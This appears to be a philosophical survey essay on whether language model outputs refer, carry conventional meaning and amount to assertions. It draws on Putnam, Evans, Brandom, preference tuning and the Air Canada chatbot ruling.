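This is an example of *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam argued for it by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But they referred to different liquids, because each community had developed its word around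 the liquid in its own surroundings.

Skeptics say that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories. People wrote "Peano" in the training text because of a chain of earlier uses leading back to Peano, and that chain can make the model's use of the name refer to him even if the model has no access to the chain.

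The chain helps only if the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't settle whether it does. They allow that belonging might require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children. They end with Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been a screen that shows him text and lets him send messages by thought. He gradually learns to write sentences like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he can refer to Peano, which suggests that being cut off from the world doesn't prevent someone from referring to things in it. But Izzy plainly wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that something without wants or intentions could belong to the community.

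Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that an intention is needed, and they cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When this person calls the aardvark, the name doesn't refer to the emperor because, according to Kripke, the speaker didn't intend to use it as others had. Stone and Stojnić answer that the speaker has coined a new word with the same spelling. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. If they are right, the example shows that a speaker can coin a new word, but not that using an old one requires an intention to keep its meaning.

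### Where the information comes from

Tracing a name back through a chain of earlier uses can also give the wrong referent. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland, which Marco Polo applied to the island by mistake. The chain leads back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island because most of what people associate with the name comes from the island. Cappelen and Dever adapted this idea to computer systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). On their principle, a system can refer to an object if the object is the main cause of a body of information the system received in training.

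This principle seems to make Luke's word "Peano" refer to Gödel, because all Luke has heard about "Peano" is that Peano proved incompleteness, and that information seems to come from Gödel's work. A model with thousands of pages about Peano in its training text doesn't have this problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise another problem for the principle. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information linked to that vector, then a chatbot that tells a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer.

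The model's later layers could distinguish the two men, as they distinguish the two senses of "bat". The example does show that the principle shouldn't be limited to training. The customer's details come from the bank's records, which the software gives the model when he asks his question. If the principle also covers information a system receives in use, the name in that message will refer to the customer.

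Hattiangadi and Schoubye object more generally that an effect needn't represent its cause. A fox causes its footprint, but the footprint isn't a name for the fox. So a causal theory also has to explain what makes the model's output a name.

Evans's later account of names could help. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he distinguished a name's *producers*, who can recognize the thing it names and learn new facts about it, from its *consumers*, who rely on the information that producers pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model can be a consumer too, because it has stored the information that goes with a name and can use that information flexibly. A model trained only on text would be a consumer of every name it used, which explains what is unusual about it without making its words meaningless. But Evans required speakers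 to intend to take part in a particular practice of using a name, a requirement that Grindrod drops.

Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory to words. On that theory, people keep using a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and a new use has the word's meaning if that benefit helps explain why it occurred. "Madrid" fits this description if the model produces the word because of patterns in its training text, and those patterns exist only because people used the word to talk about Madrid. The ants' marks don't fit it, because their resemblance to words is a coincidence. The theory is harder to apply to a crude program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it. Such a program also depends on what people wrote, but it picks up much less of what led them to use each word. It isn't clear from the theory how much a program has to pick up.

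### Copies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald start with cases where a machine clearly produces meaningful text without intending anything. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because its shape comes from a word the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call the original word's meaning *basic* and the copy's meaning *derivative*.

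Copying single words isn't enough to produce a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that copies words one after another, picking each at random from its training text. Each word has derivative meaning, but most of the strings are gibberish. Occasionally the program will produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck. They think that even this string isn't a sentence, and they compare it to sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of one.

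A different program takes an existing sentence and replaces each name with a random one. From the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." Perhaps nobody has written that sentence before, but it seems meaningful and false. Unlike the random word picker, this program reliably keeps the grammar of the original. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence can have derivative meaning if its words come from meaningful text and the process that combined them is sensitive to suitable features of that text.

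They offer a rough test for this sensitivity. The output should reliably have a certain feature if the training text has it, and should lack it otherwise. For modern language models, they propose that the feature is *intelligibility*. An expression is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions.

This proposal doesn't easily cover names that a model makes up. Asked to give a historical figure a new name, GPT-4 wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The description fits Robespierre, but nobody had used the name for him before, so its reference can't come from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald take such cases as evidence that models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who writes a similar description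 with the politician Paul Barras in mind, having muddled the facts, and they think the text is still about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended. This seems right if the aim is to describe someone whom readers can identify. The friend's intention might matter in other settings, for instance if the friend went on to tell stories about Barras under the new name.

### The designers' intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that designers' intentions can give a chatbot's outputs meaning even if the chatbot has no intentions of its own. On this view, ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers to questions. A thermostat's display can likewise truly state the temperature of a room, although the thermostat intends nothing. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, like Davidson's Swampman, would state no truths, since nobody designed it. The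 paper rejects Steffen Koch's claim that a model borrows the reference of names from the people who wrote its training text, arguing that training uses the text only as data about which words occur together. Someone who counts how often "and" appears in Kant's books doesn't borrow anything from Kant in this way either.

The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison with counting "and" also understates what training extracts from text, and the essay itself says that a kind of semantics emerges from the process.

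Designers' intentions best explain the general features of a chatbot's output. Its developers presumably want it to answer in English when users write in English, and that might be enough to connect its strings to English. But they didn't choose the sentence about Madrid, and they had never heard of Guinzburg's essays when ChatGPT wrote "them", so something else must determine what such words refer to. It would also be odd if meaning depended on the designers' wish for truth. If a company wanted its chatbot only to keep people talking, the chatbot's sentences could still be false.

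### When people say what they didn't mean

Stone and Stojnić argue that a speaker's intentions don't determine what a sentence means, even when the speaker is a person. In their main example, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to receive her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although he meant neither that patient nor that time. In another example, the doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who then tests a patient.

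In these cases, the words mean something different from what the doctor had in mind. But the doctor did intend to communicate something, so the cases don't show that words can have meaning without any intention. They also conflict with the judgment Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect people to make about Sita, whose intention seemed to determine which kind of bat she was talking about. Perhaps intentions matter more for some expressions than for others.

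Slips of the tongue are better evidence. A speaker who means to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has used the word "bat" without intending to. According to the models of speech production that Stone and Stojnić draw on, the idea of a racket activates an entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and some of the activation spreads to related entries. The most active entry then determines the grammar and sounds that follow. Usually this is the entry the speaker wanted, but sometimes it is a related one. Later stages can go wrong as well, as when someone says "fig beet" instead of "big feet".

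Stone and Stojnić conclude that the entry this process selects determines which word a speaker produces. Two speakers use the same word if their entries trace back through other speakers to the same coining. For example, the "racket" used in sports and the "racket" that means a loud noise are two words, because the first goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. Once a speaker has produced one of them, the conventions of English give it its ordinary meaning.

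A skeptic can reply that the person who says "tennis bat" still intends to speak English. The slip shows that speakers don't need a separate intention for each word, but not that they need no intentions at all. Stone and Stojnić therefore need to show that the selection process is enough by itself.

They argue that something similar happens in language models. During training, the vectors for "racket" move in one direction when words like "serve" and "fault" are nearby, and in another when words like "din" and "banging" are. The model ends up with two patterns that behave like separate vocabulary entries, each learned from text in which people used the corresponding word. When the model writes "racket", one of these patterns helps determine the output, whereas a wave has no stored words to select from.

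This is the best of the proposed connections to English, because it excludes the wave without requiring the model to have a mind. It is also partly testable, since researchers can look for the patterns and check whether they affect the output. The studies of BERT show that such patterns exist, but not that they control what a chatbot writes.

Stone and Stojnić's account also sets a deliberately low standard. They accept that a simple program could produce meaningful text by finding relevant passages and joining them with paraphrases. Lederman and Mahowald's random word picker wouldn't meet the standard, even though it copies real words, because the account also requires the words to fit together in a coherent conversation.

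### Pronouns and the structure of a conversation

Words like "he", "that" and "them" are a problem for any theory of meaning that doesn't appeal to speakers' intentions, because the conventions of English don't specify who "he" is on a given occasion. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions do much more to determine what such words refer to than most philosophers think. In their example, "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz poked him because of the tickling, but Stanley if the sentence is comparing what Phil did with what Liz did. So the relation between the two halves of the sentence determines what the pronoun refers to.

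A defender of intentions could say that listeners use this relation as a clue to what the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Most people think the speaker has mistakenly called Reagan "her". If listeners were only looking for the most likely intention, they would take "her" to be Thatcher. The Reagan reading seems to persist even if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule of English links the pronoun to the name in the matching position.

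On their view, such rules also apply to chatbots. When ChatGPT asked Guinzburg to send "those pieces" and then said that it would read "them", both expressions referred to her essays because the conversation had made the essays prominent. The rules also let us describe ChatGPT as answering her questions and withdrawing earlier statements, without assuming that it intended to.

Stone and Stojnić's account leaves a gap in cases like the one about Phil and Stanley. The relation between the two halves of the sentence determines who "him" refers to, but something has to determine what that relation is. For a human speaker, that might be a plan for the whole sentence. They could say that a model selects a relation the same way it selects a word, but their evidence concerns word senses and grammatical patterns. Until there is similar evidence about these relations, some of a chatbot's pronouns may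 have no definite reference. That wouldn't affect the Madrid sentence, which has no pronouns.

### The photocopier and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have three objections to the idea that a model's output inherits its meaning. One is that a model, unlike a copier, doesn't preserve meaning. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson wrote the original with certain intentions and the machine didn't change the text. But a photograph of an ant's trail has no more meaning than the trail itself, and someone who copied out Carson's book carelessly enough would lose her meaning.

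A model's new sentences have no originals to copy, and neither do most sentences that people write. If someone writes "Barack Obama was born in 1564" for the first time, the sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together. For its new sentences to have their ordinary meaning, a model therefore needs to preserve words and grammar rather than whole sentences.

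Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to defining derivative meaning through intelligibility. Any string is intelligible in infinitely many possible languages, so they think being intelligible in one of them shows only that readers can assign the string a meaning. But people actually use English, and the model's words come from what they wrote. This connects the model's output to one of those possible languages, which weakens the objection.

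Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining objection is more original. Suppose that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the text were the same, training would presumably produce a model with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns in the text and not to its intelligibility.

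This doesn't work as a use of Lederman and Mahowald's test. The example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible, since people who speak English* can understand text in English*. They could also understand the model's output, as the test requires. A photocopier would produce the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. If the English* copy means what the English* page means, it is hard to see why the model's output couldn't get its meaning from English* text in a similar way.

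People write "It's raining, so take an umbrella" partly because of what rain and umbrellas are like. If "raining" meant sunny and the other words kept their meanings, people would write different sentences, and the statistics would change. To have the same statistics as English, English* would need to change all the meanings together in a way that left every pattern of use the same. Such a language may be possible in principle, but the patterns in real text depend partly on what the text means.

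The objection may also count against people, depending on how they learned their words. A person on Twin Earth could have the same beliefs and experiences as someone here and still refer to a different liquid. Luke's brain might also be the same if his community had always used "Peano" for a different mathematician, provided he had read the same sentence. If having the same inner states in both situations prevented a word from having its ordinary meaning, much of human language would be meaningless.

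Most words are different, however. A child who grew up among speakers of English* might hear "cat" when people pointed at spoons, and her brain would develop differently as a result. Because people see and handle things, they are sensitive to the meanings of many words in a way that a model trained only on text is not. Izzy is closer to such a model, because he too learns only from text. A model trained on captioned photographs is closer to the child, because English* captions would pair the same pictures with different words and so produce different weights.

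The objection therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw. The meaning of a text-only model's words depends heavily on the people who wrote its training text, and much less on anything inside the model. That is a reason to call the meaning derivative, but not to deny that the words have meaning.

### What conventional meaning settles

The case for conventional meaning is therefore stronger than the case against it, at least for plain sentences like the one about Madrid. The sentence is true because Madrid is the capital of Spain, and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would have been false. A user who reads "a bat is a mammal" and thinks of cricket has misunderstood it. Guinzburg's complaint that ChatGPT told her something false about her essays can be literally correct.

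We can learn little about a system from the conventional meaning of its sentences. Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that could have produced the same conversation with Guinzburg. One is secretly a very fast evil demon with an otherwise human mind, another is a simple program that stitches passages together, and the third is an actual chatbot. On their view, the sentences mean the same in all three cases. The demon knows that it hasn't read the essays and wants to deceive her, while the simple program has no view about the essays.

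If the meaning is the same in all three cases, it doesn't show whether a chatbot is more like the demon or the program. Similarly, in the English* example, the same weights would produce sentences with different meanings in a different community, so the conventional meaning of a text-only model's sentences doesn't depend only on the model's own states. The Madrid sentence would mean something for the model only if the model had suitable states of its own or some standing in the practice of making claims.

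## Whether a language model can undertake commitments of its own

A pharmacist weighs out powder, reads "five grams" on the scale and tells a colleague that the dose is ready. The colleague can hold the pharmacist to this claim, but neither holds the scale to anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a similar account of chatbots, in which their outputs can lead people to keep score of commitments although the chatbots keep no score themselves. A language model would then be an object that people use in discursive practice, the practice of making claims and giving reasons for them. To participate, it would have to take on commitments, be able to lose its entitlement to them, and hold other speakers to theirs.

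### What Brandom thought a machine would have to do

Brandom discussed artificial intelligence in a chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), which he first gave as a lecture. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) starts from the question of what someone must do to count as saying something. He therefore asks whether machines could do this, not whether they could feel anything.

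He argued against *AI-functionalism*, his name for the view that an algorithm could combine simple abilities, which creatures without language can have, into the ability to speak. In the same way, someone who can multiply, subtract and follow instructions can combine these abilities to do long division, even if they have never heard of it. But the simple abilities must not require language, since otherwise the theory would assume the ability it is meant to explain.

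Brandom thought one of the necessary abilities does require language. Suppose a woman learns that her refrigerator has stopped. She should give up her belief that the milk is cold, and perhaps her plan to stay out until evening, but keep nearly everything else she believes. No fixed list could cover what she should reconsider, because that depends on her other beliefs. She also has to ignore countless other changes. Jerry Fodor, for example, invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on, so every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon when he switches it off. Brandom argued that only language users can ignore changes like these, because only language lets anyone think about such strange properties.

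*A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* (2012) replies that animals without language solve a similar problem. A fox that hears dogs at its usual stream has to change its route without relearning how to hunt. Brandom could answer that the fox never had fridgeons to ignore. But if a machine can also do without them, it isn't clear why it should need the ability to ignore them.

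Language models make Brandom's argument harder to defend. A running model only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and none of these steps requires language. Yet a chatbot told that the refrigerator has stopped will usually give advice about the milk and leave out irrelevant facts about particles. Either the chatbot isn't updating any commitments, or an algorithm can do what Brandom thought it couldn't. Anyone who holds that the chatbot isn't updating commitments needs a reason other than the difficulty of knowing what to ignore.

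Brandom also described acquiring language through training, in which a teacher responds to what a learner does, the learner tries again, and the teacher responds to the new attempt. Unlike an algorithm, training doesn't guarantee success, because its results depend on the learner. The pointing and praise that teach a child to talk won't teach a cat. If people learn to speak through training, the fact that engineers trained a model can't disqualify it. Whether the model qualifies depends on the kind of training and what the model got from it.

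### Learning what follows from what

In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli argues on inferentialist grounds that training on text alone could in principle give a model any concept, including concepts of color. He holds that to have a concept is to master the inferential role of an expression, and that text contains abundant evidence of which claims support or exclude which others.

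Color seems the hardest case, because a model trained only on text can't make Sellars's steps from the world into language. But someone blind from birth can know that scarlet is a kind of red, that a red strawberry is probably ripe, that nobody should judge a car's color under an orange street lamp, and that people with normal sight can usually tell red things by looking. It would be strange to deny that she understands the word "red", and if she does, someone can have a concept without being able to make one of Sellars's steps herself.

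This is a good argument about understanding, but it doesn't address commitment. A debate coach may know exactly what follows from "Taxes should rise" and how to defend it while preparing students to argue on either side. She has mastered the claim's inferential role without making the claim. A language model can likewise write a defense of either side on request. Showing that it makes claims requires finding a difference between the sentences it puts forward as true and those it merely displays.

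In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa interpret language models through three parts of Brandom's semantics: inference between sentences, substitution, and anaphora. Substitution gives names and predicates their content through the inferences that remain good when one replaces another. In anaphora, a word like "it" takes up the content of an earlier one. Arai and Tsugawa think this approach suits models because Brandom explains content without starting from intentions. They propose that tuning chatbots on human preferences supplies norms, and they combine this proposal with a consensus theory of truth. Discussions of meaning in models often separate those that have had such tuning from those that haven't. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions partly by whether they attribute semantics to language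 models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both.

The mathematics of preference tuning shows what kind of norm it could supply. A judge compares two answers to the same question, and a reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Training lowers the quantity

−ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the Madrid answer scores 2 and the Barcelona answer scores 0. The reward model then predicts that a judge will prefer Madrid with a probability of about 0.88. The penalty is about 0.13 if the judge does and about 2.13 if the judge prefers Barcelona. If nine out of ten judges prefer Madrid, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 0.9, which happens when the scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. If nine out of ten preferred Barcelona, the difference would be the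 same size in Barcelona's favor. The later tuning of the language model on these scores also includes a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

The score therefore measures how often judges approve of an answer. Brandom would presumably reject this as another attempt to reduce norms to regularities in what people reward. A consensus theory of truth makes the difficulty worse, because the model's sentence "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would count as true if every judge believed it. Brandom, by contrast, explains at length how a whole village could be wrong about a mushroom.

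Arai and Tsugawa could make a more modest claim. Many of the judges do more than approve outputs. They try to apply standards of accuracy and relevance, and they can criticize one another for applying them badly. The judges are therefore subject to norms, and tuning shapes the model to meet those norms. But a norm can shape something without binding it. A gardener who trains a pear tree against a wall follows standards of good pruning, but the tree has no obligation to meet them.

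### Whether training on statistics can teach a norm

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* presents the opposing case, which Sambrotta (2026) reports and endorses in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The central claim is that models conform to patterns that look like rules but don't follow any rules. Children learn to speak when other people treat what they say as right or wrong, whereas a model learns which words tend to occur together. Fine-tuning adds feedback, but according to Sambrotta the norms that guide the model's learning remain statistical, which is the wrong kind of norm even if the model masters them.

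One step in this argument is that statistical regularities, however sophisticated, can't amount to norms of inference. If Brandom is right about regularities, this is as true of a brain as of a language model. A complete description of which neurons fire when a student adds 68 and 57 would contain nothing about correctness either. We don't conclude from this that the student follows no rule, so we can't conclude that a model follows none because a description of its workings leaves out norms.

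The argument also infers what a model learned from how it was trained, and this inference is weak. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers below 113 and subtract 113 whenever the total was 113 or more. They gave it less than a third of the possible sums. The network first memorized those sums and did badly on the others. After much longer training, it got the others right too. The researchers found that it represented numbers as positions around circles and added them by combining rotations. Removing the parts of the calculation that used these rotations made its answers much worse.

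Training only pushed the network towards the right symbol after each pair of numbers. "It learned which symbols go together" fairly describes the early network but leaves out what the later one does. A language model might similarly learn that "scarlet" supports "red" because this helps it predict text. The addition network doesn't resolve Kripke's skeptical problem, since its workings are as open to reinterpretation as any calculator's. But it shows that we can't tell what a model learned just from knowing that it was trained on statistics.

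Sambrotta's stronger argument is that someone who treats what a child says as wrong takes her to have undertaken a commitment and to be answerable for it. But a judge who picks the better of two chatbot answers need not take the chatbot to be answerable for anything.

This differs from how adults correct each other, but it doesn't clearly separate a model from a one-year-old. At first, a child's speech falls only under Sellars's ought-to-be's, and her parents can't seriously hold her to what she says, though they may pretend to by asking whether she is sure that the cow is a dog. Judges relate to a model's outputs in much the same way. They understand a standard that the learner need not understand, and they reward outputs that meet it.

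Some differences between training a model and teaching a child are of degree. Most of a model's training consists in predicting text, with no one judging the results, and children too learn a good deal by overhearing people who aren't talking to them. People also don't have to do all the correcting. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, and used the results for further training. This looks a little like the stage when children start to correct each other. The norms can't come from this process, though, because a model that applies written principles must already be able to tell what satisfies them, and if it needs further principles for that, Brandom's regress of rules begins again.

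The clearest difference between a child and most language models is that the child can both discuss a correction and retain it. When a father tells his daughter that a lime is green, she can ask why, argue, and remember the answer the next day. A model's lasting corrections happen during training, where nobody talks with it about its mistakes. Users can give it reasons in conversation, but the model usually won't keep them, because its parameters don't change. Calling training "correction" is therefore only partly apt. Engineers could narrow this gap, so it doesn't show that models can never join the practice.

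Sambrotta concludes that models lack normative status. But on Brandom's theory, people have this status partly because others recognize them as having it, so models could lack it partly because of how people treat them. Recognition alone can't be enough, or a child could make her doll a speaker by arguing with it. The doll isn't a speaker because it does nothing with the commitments she attributes to it. To find out whether a model does anything with such commitments, we have to examine its behavior, because we can't tell from a description of its training.

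### Sensitive to norms but not responsible

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a middle position by separating two abilities that mature speakers have together. *Norm-sensitivity* is the ability to track norms and adjust to them. *Norm-responsibility* is the ability to recognize oneself as bound by norms and to answer for breaking them. Leighton thinks language models have the first and entirely lack the second.

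As evidence of sensitivity, Leighton describes a user who asks what Paris is known for and gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologizes and mentions that town's replica of the tower, which has a cowboy hat. The user and the model have repaired a misunderstanding, and the user can go on to plan a trip. Leighton thinks this is enough for a kind of participation, whichever theory of meaning is true. The model's outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as claims in a discussion, but the commitments belong to people.

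Leighton's argument against responsibility relies on what happens after a conversation ends. A user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees and apologizes. If the user starts a new conversation and asks what the capital is, the model may well answer "Sydney". Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything. The model resembles another of his examples, a map of Pittsburgh, which doesn't change when the city opens a new street unless someone redraws it.

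But the failure may show only that the model has no record of the earlier conversation. A person with severe amnesia can assert something at breakfast, withdraw it after hearing a good objection, and assert it again at lunch. We would still say that she had made claims, though other people had to keep track of them for her. Leighton can reply that at breakfast she at least understood the claim as hers. His case therefore depends on whether the model understands its claims as its own, and its lack of memory is only a sign that it doesn't.

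Many chatbots can now store notes and read them in later conversations, but Leighton argues that this still doesn't give them ownership of their commitments. To own its commitments, a system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and take responsibility for reconciling any conflict by defending, revising or withdrawing something. According to Leighton, present systems treat earlier text as just another influence on the next word. Asked about a moral dilemma twice, a model may reason its way to opposite conclusions and show no sign of tension. He presents this as a familiar pattern but doesn't measure how often it happens. The example is also a fair test only if the model has access to both conclusions, since nobody can reconcile a claim with one they have no record of.

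Leighton calls the gap between sensitivity and responsibility conceptual and says that better training won't close it, but he also says that he is describing current architectures, not what artificial systems could ever do. These remarks are compatible if the distinction is conceptual but which side of it a given system falls on is an empirical question. He calls what is missing "commitment-keeping architecture", which sounds like something engineers could try to build.

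Leighton also demands more than Brandom does, because he thinks a responsible speaker must be self-conscious and recognize its claims as its own. But Brandom's recruit was bound by taking the shilling even if he had no idea what he was doing, and a railway company can be bound by its timetable though it has no single consciousness. Leighton could reply that the company contains people who understand timetables and that the recruit could learn what he had done. Even so, these cases suggest that self-consciousness matters more for blame than for commitment. It would be cruel to punish someone who couldn't understand the offense, but people can coherently treat a claim as withdrawn, or a speaker as unreliable, without blaming anyone.

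Reto Gubelmann, a philosopher who also works on language technology, argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) that Harnad's problem of how symbols get connected to the world arises for theories that treat thinking as manipulating inner symbols that need a meaning, but not for language models. If a word's meaning is its use in a practice governed by norms, nothing further has to connect the word to its object. But in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), he denies that the models themselves use language. He argues that, apart from a few special cases, using language means acting, and acting requires intentions. He holds that only autonomous organisms have intentions, whereas a model's purposes are set by people.

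Gubelmann takes the contrast between a tree and a watch from Kant. The parts of a tree produce and maintain one another, so a tree can regrow a branch, while a broken watch needs a watchmaker. Gubelmann thinks trained networks are slightly less like watches because their structure forms during training and no engineer specifies it in detail, which is why his title includes the words "for now".

It isn't obvious why a system would need to maintain its own body to owe someone a reason for a claim about Spain. Perhaps this matters because an organism has something to lose. People can hold a speaker to a claim partly because the speaker doesn't want to lose their trust, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a system to its word if nothing could count as a loss for it.

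### Who claims that Madrid is the capital

In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau points out that a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements, so he turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability. According to Brandom's "Asserting" (1983), a speaker who asserts something authorizes others to repeat it and reason from it, and accepts responsibility for defending it. If somebody challenges a listener who has repeated the claim, the listener can refer the challenge back to the original speaker.

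Suppose Elena has to renew her passport at her country's embassy in Spain. A chatbot outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", so she tells her husband Tom that the embassy must be there, and they book a trip. Tom later discovers the mistake and asks why she said it. If her friend Marta had told her, Elena could tell Tom to ask Marta, who would owe him an explanation. Telling him to ask the chatbot seems different, and theories of machine assertion disagree about whom he should ask.

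Philip Nickel, in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), suggest that responsibility for a machine's speech can lie with the people behind it. Nickel thinks that text-generating programs could author original messages, while law or convention could assign responsibility for them to somebody else. Green and Michel compare artificial speakers to proxies, like a spokesperson who makes a statement for a client. The program produces the utterance, but the person or company it speaks for makes the assertion.

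A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to compensate Moffatt. An airline's statement about its own fares fits the proxy theory well because the airline invites customers to rely on it and has the authority to say what the fares are.

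A general-purpose chatbot's statement about Spain fits the proxy theory less well. Sambrotta objects that there is usually no identifiable person or body who stands behind what is said in such conversations. The company that runs the chatbot has probably never considered the sentence, and it typically warns users that answers may be wrong, which is close to declining to vouch for them. Leighton spreads the responsibility among developers, who choose the training data, the businesses that deploy the model, and users, who decide how far to rely on it. But a developer who carelessly chose bad data hasn't thereby claimed that Barcelona is the capital, just as a toy company can be liable for a dangerous toy without having asserted anything. So on the proxy theory, several people may be to blame for the answer to Elena's question even though none of them asserted it. In that case, nobody would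 have asserted "Madrid is the capital of Spain" either, had the chatbot said that. But if Elena pastes the sentence into an email to Tom, she has asserted it herself.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory accepts that nobody made the claim. He compares talking with a chatbot to a kind of make-believe described by the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which people pretend something about an object to convey facts about it. Walton's example is that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Nobody believes Italy is a boot, but the pretense helps people find Crotone quickly on a map. Mallory holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only within the pretense. It is therefore only within the pretense that the chatbot told Elena about Barcelona and ought to take it back. Literally, she consulted an instrument that gave a bad reading, and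 nobody has to give up anything except her own belief.

A pretense account of *asserting* is more plausible than a pretense account of *meaning*, and people can accept one without the other. The output can be a false sentence of English even if Elena only pretends that someone asserted it. Sambrotta uses make-believe in roughly this limited way, to explain why outputs resemble assertions so closely. He calls them "degenerate speech acts", following J. L. Austin's work on ceremonies that misfire. A passer-by who pronounces a couple married uses the right words, but the couple remains unmarried. Likewise, on Sambrotta's view, the chatbot's words have the form of a claim, but there is no agent whom the claim could bind.

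In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne reject both the proxy theory and the fiction. They think there are weighty reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert, and that child development shows how to take both sets of reasons into account. A small child moves gradually from naming things to making claims, so at some stage her remarks must be neither assertions nor mere noise. Williams and Bayne call these remarks *proto-assertions* and place chatbot outputs in the same category. On this view, the Barcelona sentence is the chatbot's own proto-assertion. Tom can object to it, and the chatbot can withdraw it in the limited way that a three-year-old can withdraw a remark, while adults remain responsible for any harm.

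Sambrotta replies that a child has an incomplete grasp of inferential norms, while a model responds to norms of another kind. That reply infers from a model's statistical training that its learning is statistical too, an inference the addition network undermines. A better objection is that the child's early remarks count partly because she is developing toward full assertion and adults treat her accordingly. A model with fixed settings isn't developing, at least until developers train its successor. Williams and Bayne can answer that someone who never develops past an intermediate stage is still at that stage. Their category then describes the case fairly well, but Tom still needs to know which features of assertion are present and which are missing.

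### What a sanction would have to change

In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, because the function of its outputs is to continue a text. A model tuned for correctness may satisfy that condition, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second. On their view, neither the Madrid sentence nor the Barcelona sentence is the model's assertion, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Sambrotta accepts both conditions and adds that a speaker must respond to inferential norms.

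Whether anyone can sanction a model depends on what "the model" is. The same trained network may be answering thousands of people at once, telling Elena "Barcelona" and someone else "Madrid". If the network is the speaker, it is committed to incompatible claims and, by Brandom's rules, entitled to neither. If each conversation is a separate speaker, neither speaker is committed to both claims, but the one Elena was talking to is no longer there to sanction after she closes the window.

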